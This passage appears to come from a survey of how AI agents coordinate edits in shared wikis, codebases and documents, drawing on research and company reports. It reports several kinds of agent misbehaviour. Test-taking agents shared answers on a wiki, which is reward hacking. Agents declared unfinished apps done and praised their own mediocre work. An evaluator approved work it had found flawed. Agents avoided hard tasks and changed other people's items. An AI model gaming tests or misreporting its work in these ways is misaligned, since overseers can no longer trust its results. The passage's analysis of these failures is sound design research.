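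Paliskara and colleagues, Khatua and colleagues, Pugachev, and Anthropic didn't test an edit limit or a germaneness rule. The tasks in *CooperBench* would suit such an experiment because software already merges the agents' changes and checks them with tests that the agents can't see. Researchers could let one group of pairs edit freely, limit how many lines pairs in a second group may change, and require a third group to justify each change by the feature it serves. The limit would have to be high enough to allow a correct solution, or the pairs would fail however well they cooperated.

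## Reports from AI agents in real shared workspaces

AI agents already share wikis, knowledge bases and large codebases outside the laboratory. Reports from these workspaces often cover more agents and longer projects than the experiments do, but nobody ran the same project under different edit rules. The reports are therefore more useful for identifying problems than for working out which restriction would solve them.

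### Agents on a small German wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI's evaluation systems wrote thousands of notes on a small German wiki. Many of the agents were taking a timed test in which each question required a number from a public statistics website. An agent that had reached the fourth question would write down its earlier questions and answers so that agents still on the second could prepare. Cooperating on a shared text in this way can be a form of reward hacking, because the notes helped the agents but scores no longer measured what one agent could find out by itself.

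In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the complete record, which contains 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames, excluding human accounts. They focused on the 1,201 usernames that had edited at least one page about a test question. In their first edit to such a page, 403 created a new page and 798 added to an existing one.

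The agents remembered nothing from one run to the next, so later agents could learn from earlier ones only through the wiki's pages. A typical username was active for two hours, while a typical page stayed up for about two weeks before the wiki's moderator deleted it.

### Copying whatever is visible

The wiki had no directory of its pages, and its only overall list showed the latest edits, newest first. When agents added to a page they had not edited before, the page appeared in the last 100 edits 89% of the time. Agents chose a page with 20 of those 100 edits about a fifth of the time.

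Agents' choice of page depended much more on how visible it was on the list than on how many earlier writers it had. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, agents chose a page with ten lines on the list about eight times as often as a page with one. When pages were equally visible, extra writers made little difference once a page had a few. Each edit also moved its page back to the top of the list, where it attracted more edits.

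De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this pattern with simulated agents that had no information about the pages' contents. Each agent opened a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 edits. At least 20 usernames edited 2.8% of pages in the simulation and 3.1% in the real record.

Agents copied wording in a similar way. For example, some pages called the fourth question "R4" and others called it "#4". Let ρ be the share of earlier uses on a page that took form A instead of form B. The chance that the next writer uses A is

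μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ,

where μ_A is the chance of writing A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the chance of writing B when it contains only A.

When both of these are small, the first writer has a lasting influence. Suppose one page starts with "R4" and another with "#4", and nine more agents then use one of the two terms on each page. For terms invented on the wiki, μ_A and μ_B add up to 0.09 on average, and the expected share of "R4" is still 84 percentage points higher on the first page than on the second. For typographic choices, such as whether to write "confirmed" in capitals, the sum is 0.28 and the gap would be 57 points. Agents had their own typographic habits and sometimes ignored the page.

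De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first, or writes while the others are quiet, can steer later agents without access to their models or instructions. An append-only rule wouldn't prevent this, because steering requires only added text. It could make a bad convention harder to remove, since the old uses would stay on the page for agents to copy.

The record shows only what each agent could have read, not what it did read. Agents with the same task ran at about the same time, so some may have chosen a recent page because it concerned their own question. That would explain the choice of page better than the choice between "R4" and "#4". The researchers measured copied wording rather than copied answers, so it is unclear how readily a false answer would have spread.

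### Notes that were hard to find

The agents never built an index of the wiki, though they could have. When they stopped writing, the wiki had 3,769 pages and only 1,022 links between them, and 88% of the pages had no incoming link. Once a page dropped off the list of recent edits, an agent could find it only by guessing its name.

These agents avoided the growing work of rereading everything by looking mainly at recent edits, but they then made little use of older notes that nobody had deleted yet.

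The missing links may have done little harm here, because an agent taking a timed test mainly needs notes from the last few hours. In a knowledge base meant to last for years, failing to add links would waste much more work. A designer could have software generate an index, or assign one agent to write it. Even an append-only rule would allow this, since an index only adds links.

De Marzo and colleagues analysed the lines each edit added, so their results don't show how often agents changed or removed each other's text.

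### Reading the builders' accounts

Most other reports warrant more caution because they come from companies that build agents. Anthropic, Chroma and Cursor all sell products related to the systems they describe, and they choose which projects to write about. They also tend to change several things between versions of a system, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

A company's admission of failure is usually more credible than its claim of success, because it has less reason to exaggerate a failure. But even a failure can be good advertising if the company's product replaces the method that failed.

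### A checklist with one editable field

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes how a series of coding agents can continue each other's work on an app. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. In this one, each agent starts with no memory of earlier sessions. Anthropic had found that agents often tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of space in their context windows halfway through. Later in a project, an agent might see that some features worked and declare the app finished.

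The harness therefore has a first agent turn the user's request into a list of features. The list for a copy of the Claude website had more than 200. Each entry has a description, steps for testing the feature and a field called "passes", which starts as false. Later agents pick one feature at a time, build it, test it in a browser and change the field to true if it works. According to the training provider JR Academy, they may not change the list in any other way, including by removing or editing test items.

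This rule stops an agent from finishing early by deleting the features it hasn't built. In *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk about their work at Anthropic, Prabaker and Wilson (2026) said the list uses JSON, a structured data format, because the company's models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. The format doesn't prevent destructive edits. To guarantee that, software would have to compare the old and new lists and reject any change outside the "passes" field.

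Even a perfectly enforced rule would let an agent mark a broken feature as passing. In a 2026 follow-up, *Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic reported that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. The company therefore added a separate evaluator agent, which clicks through the running app and sends failed work back. At first the evaluator often found real problems, decided they were unimportant and approved the work. Anthropic revised the evaluator's instructions several times before its grading seemed reasonable.

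Anthropic compared the new harness with a single agent by having each build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked finished, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness built one that made playable games, at more than 20 times the cost. The harness also had a planning agent and ran for much longer, so this one comparison doesn't isolate the value of separate grading.

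Wilson said that the first agent's protected list could also force later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions, much as a cumulative limit protects errors in an original text. In the newer harness, the planner describes the product only in broad terms, and the builder and evaluator then agree on detailed tests before each stage of the work. This makes the plan easier to correct, but the builder now helps write the tests for its own work, so the evaluator has to reject tests that are too easy.

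When Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.6, it removed parts of the harness one at a time to see which still helped. The model no longer needed the work divided into short stages. The evaluator still helped with difficult parts but wasted money on tasks the model could already do reliably. Designers should likewise retest edit restrictions when they change models, since a rule that prevented one model's mistakes may only slow down the next.

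### Merging prose line by line

Chroma, which makes search software for AI, uses a swarm of agents to write a wiki from company data and records of coding agents' work. Each agent takes a batch of this material, searches for relevant pages and updates them. Escriva explains in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that an early version combined the agents' edits with Git, the system most programmers use to track and merge changes. This method discarded more finished work than any other Chroma tried.

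Git merges text line by line. This often suits code, where an edit usually affects a few lines and a person can resolve any conflict. It works less well for prose. If a file stores each paragraph as one long line, and one agent corrects a paragraph's first sentence while another adds a date to its last, Git reports a conflict because both changed the same line. A reader could easily combine the two edits, but if the system keeps only one agent's version, the other agent's work is lost. An agent that summarises or reorganises a page causes even more conflicts because it changes most of the lines.

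Chroma's replacement gives one agent at a time control of a page:

1. An agent locks a page when it first reads it, so no other agent can change it.
2. If an agent with an older batch needs a page that an agent with a newer batch has locked, the newer one releases its locks and tries again later.
3. Any page that the interrupted agent has already updated stays updated.

In step 3, a conventional database would undo the interrupted agent's changes and start again. Escriva argues that this makes sense for software that can repeat its work in milliseconds, but an agent may need minutes and a lot of paid computation to redo its work. A fact the agent added to one page also remains useful even if the agent never reached the next.

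The drawback is that related pages can contradict each other. For example, an agent might update the page about a company's servers but be interrupted before it updates the page about backups, which still names the old server. Chroma accepts this risk. The lock also restricts only when an agent may edit a page, so an agent that holds it can still rewrite the page badly. Chroma relies on the model to make sound edits.

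Escriva's explanation of why line-based merging handles prose badly is convincing because it follows from how Git works. The claim that Git lost the most work is harder to generalise, because it comes from one company's workload and supports the design that company sells.

### Coding agents working in parallel

Agents can overwrite each other's work even when each one only adds files. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, describes two Claude agents working in separate copies of an app's code. Each created a file numbered 267 that described a different change to the app's database, and the second file silently overwrote the first. An append-only check on each copy could have passed both files, because each agent had only added one. To catch the overwrite, the check would also have to run against the shared version when the copies were combined.

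Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a much larger project that ran into a similar problem. Over two weeks in early 2026, 16 Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. An agent claimed a task by adding a file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to pick another.

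This worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. When they moved on to compiling the Linux operating system, they all found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by changing the test instead of the agents' permissions. An existing compiler compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. Different agents then found bugs in different files.

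The agents also often duplicated existing code, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. Stricter automatic tests on each change helped, but Carlini never fully solved the problem.

Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had less success letting agents claim tasks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents were supposed to lock a shared file before claiming tasks in it. Some held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and others edited the file without locking it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor's experience suggests that designers shouldn't rely on agents to release locks themselves. Chroma's software instead makes an agent give up its locks when an older job needs the page.

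Cursor next let agents read the file freely but rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes for long periods without making progress. An edit limit could encourage the same behavior, because small, safe changes always comply with it. Rewarding agents for finished features instead of accepted edits would discourage this.

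Lin attributes this behaviour to the lack of a hierarchy. When Cursor had some agents plan tasks and others carry them out, most of the coordination problems went away. Hundreds of agents then wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, with few conflicts. The number of lines is weak evidence of the browser's quality, but Cursor kept the two roles in a later system that rebuilt the database program SQLite.

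Carlini's agents had no planner, yet they built a compiler that worked on many real programs. They may have managed without one because the compiler's tests already divided much of the work into clear, separate tasks. The two companies also used different models and harnesses, so neither account shows that a planner is always necessary.

The accounts also differ on whether one agent should clean up the others' work. Cursor dropped an integrator agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, because it created more bottlenecks than it removed. Carlini's agent for merging duplicates could work alongside the others without approving their changes. A pipeline may therefore be able to consolidate its text without making every edit wait for the consolidating agent's approval.

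### People writing with agents in one document

Lehmann and colleagues studied human teams whose AI agents could only comment. Their account is more systematic, with interviews and logs from all but one of the teams. The 30 participants were mostly university staff and students, and their median age was 27. They worked on their own writing projects or, if they had none, an essay about AI in daily life.

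The participants treated agents as belonging to whoever created them. One said of a partner, "I considered his agents to be him." Anyone could edit the profile that set an agent's role and skills, but the logs contain only 11 such edits, and the agent's creator made ten of them. Some people wanted to be sure their agent would still behave as they expected.

They had no such reluctance about using each other's agents or accepting suggestions written for someone else. People accepted 136 suggestions that agents had made in reply to a person's comment, and 48 of these were replies to a teammate's comment. They took an hour on average to accept those 48, compared with about two minutes for replies to their own comments. A few very long delays raised the first average, but they also show that a suggestion written for someone else could wait a long time for a decision.

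Six of the teams also divided the document, for example by giving each person a section. A member of another team said they each had their own parts of the text and wanted to keep their own style. Lehmann and colleagues had not imposed an ownership rule. Members of nearly all the teams knew each other before the study, so ordinary politeness may have been enough to keep them to their own parts. AI agents are less predictable. Newer Claude models mostly kept to their own files when building a game, but agents that shared a food order often changed other people's items.

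Almost a quarter of the participants said they did not feel in control of the text, even though agents were not allowed to edit it. Most preferred to call on an agent when they wanted one, and only 7 of the 67 tasks they set up could start automatically. One participant "really hated the idea of it doing stuff when I was not there."

The study had no comparison group whose agents could edit directly, so it can't show whether the restriction made people more or less comfortable. It does suggest that people want to control when an agent acts as well as what it may change. A designer could let agents prepare suggestions at any time but show them only when someone asks, although the team might then miss an urgent correction.
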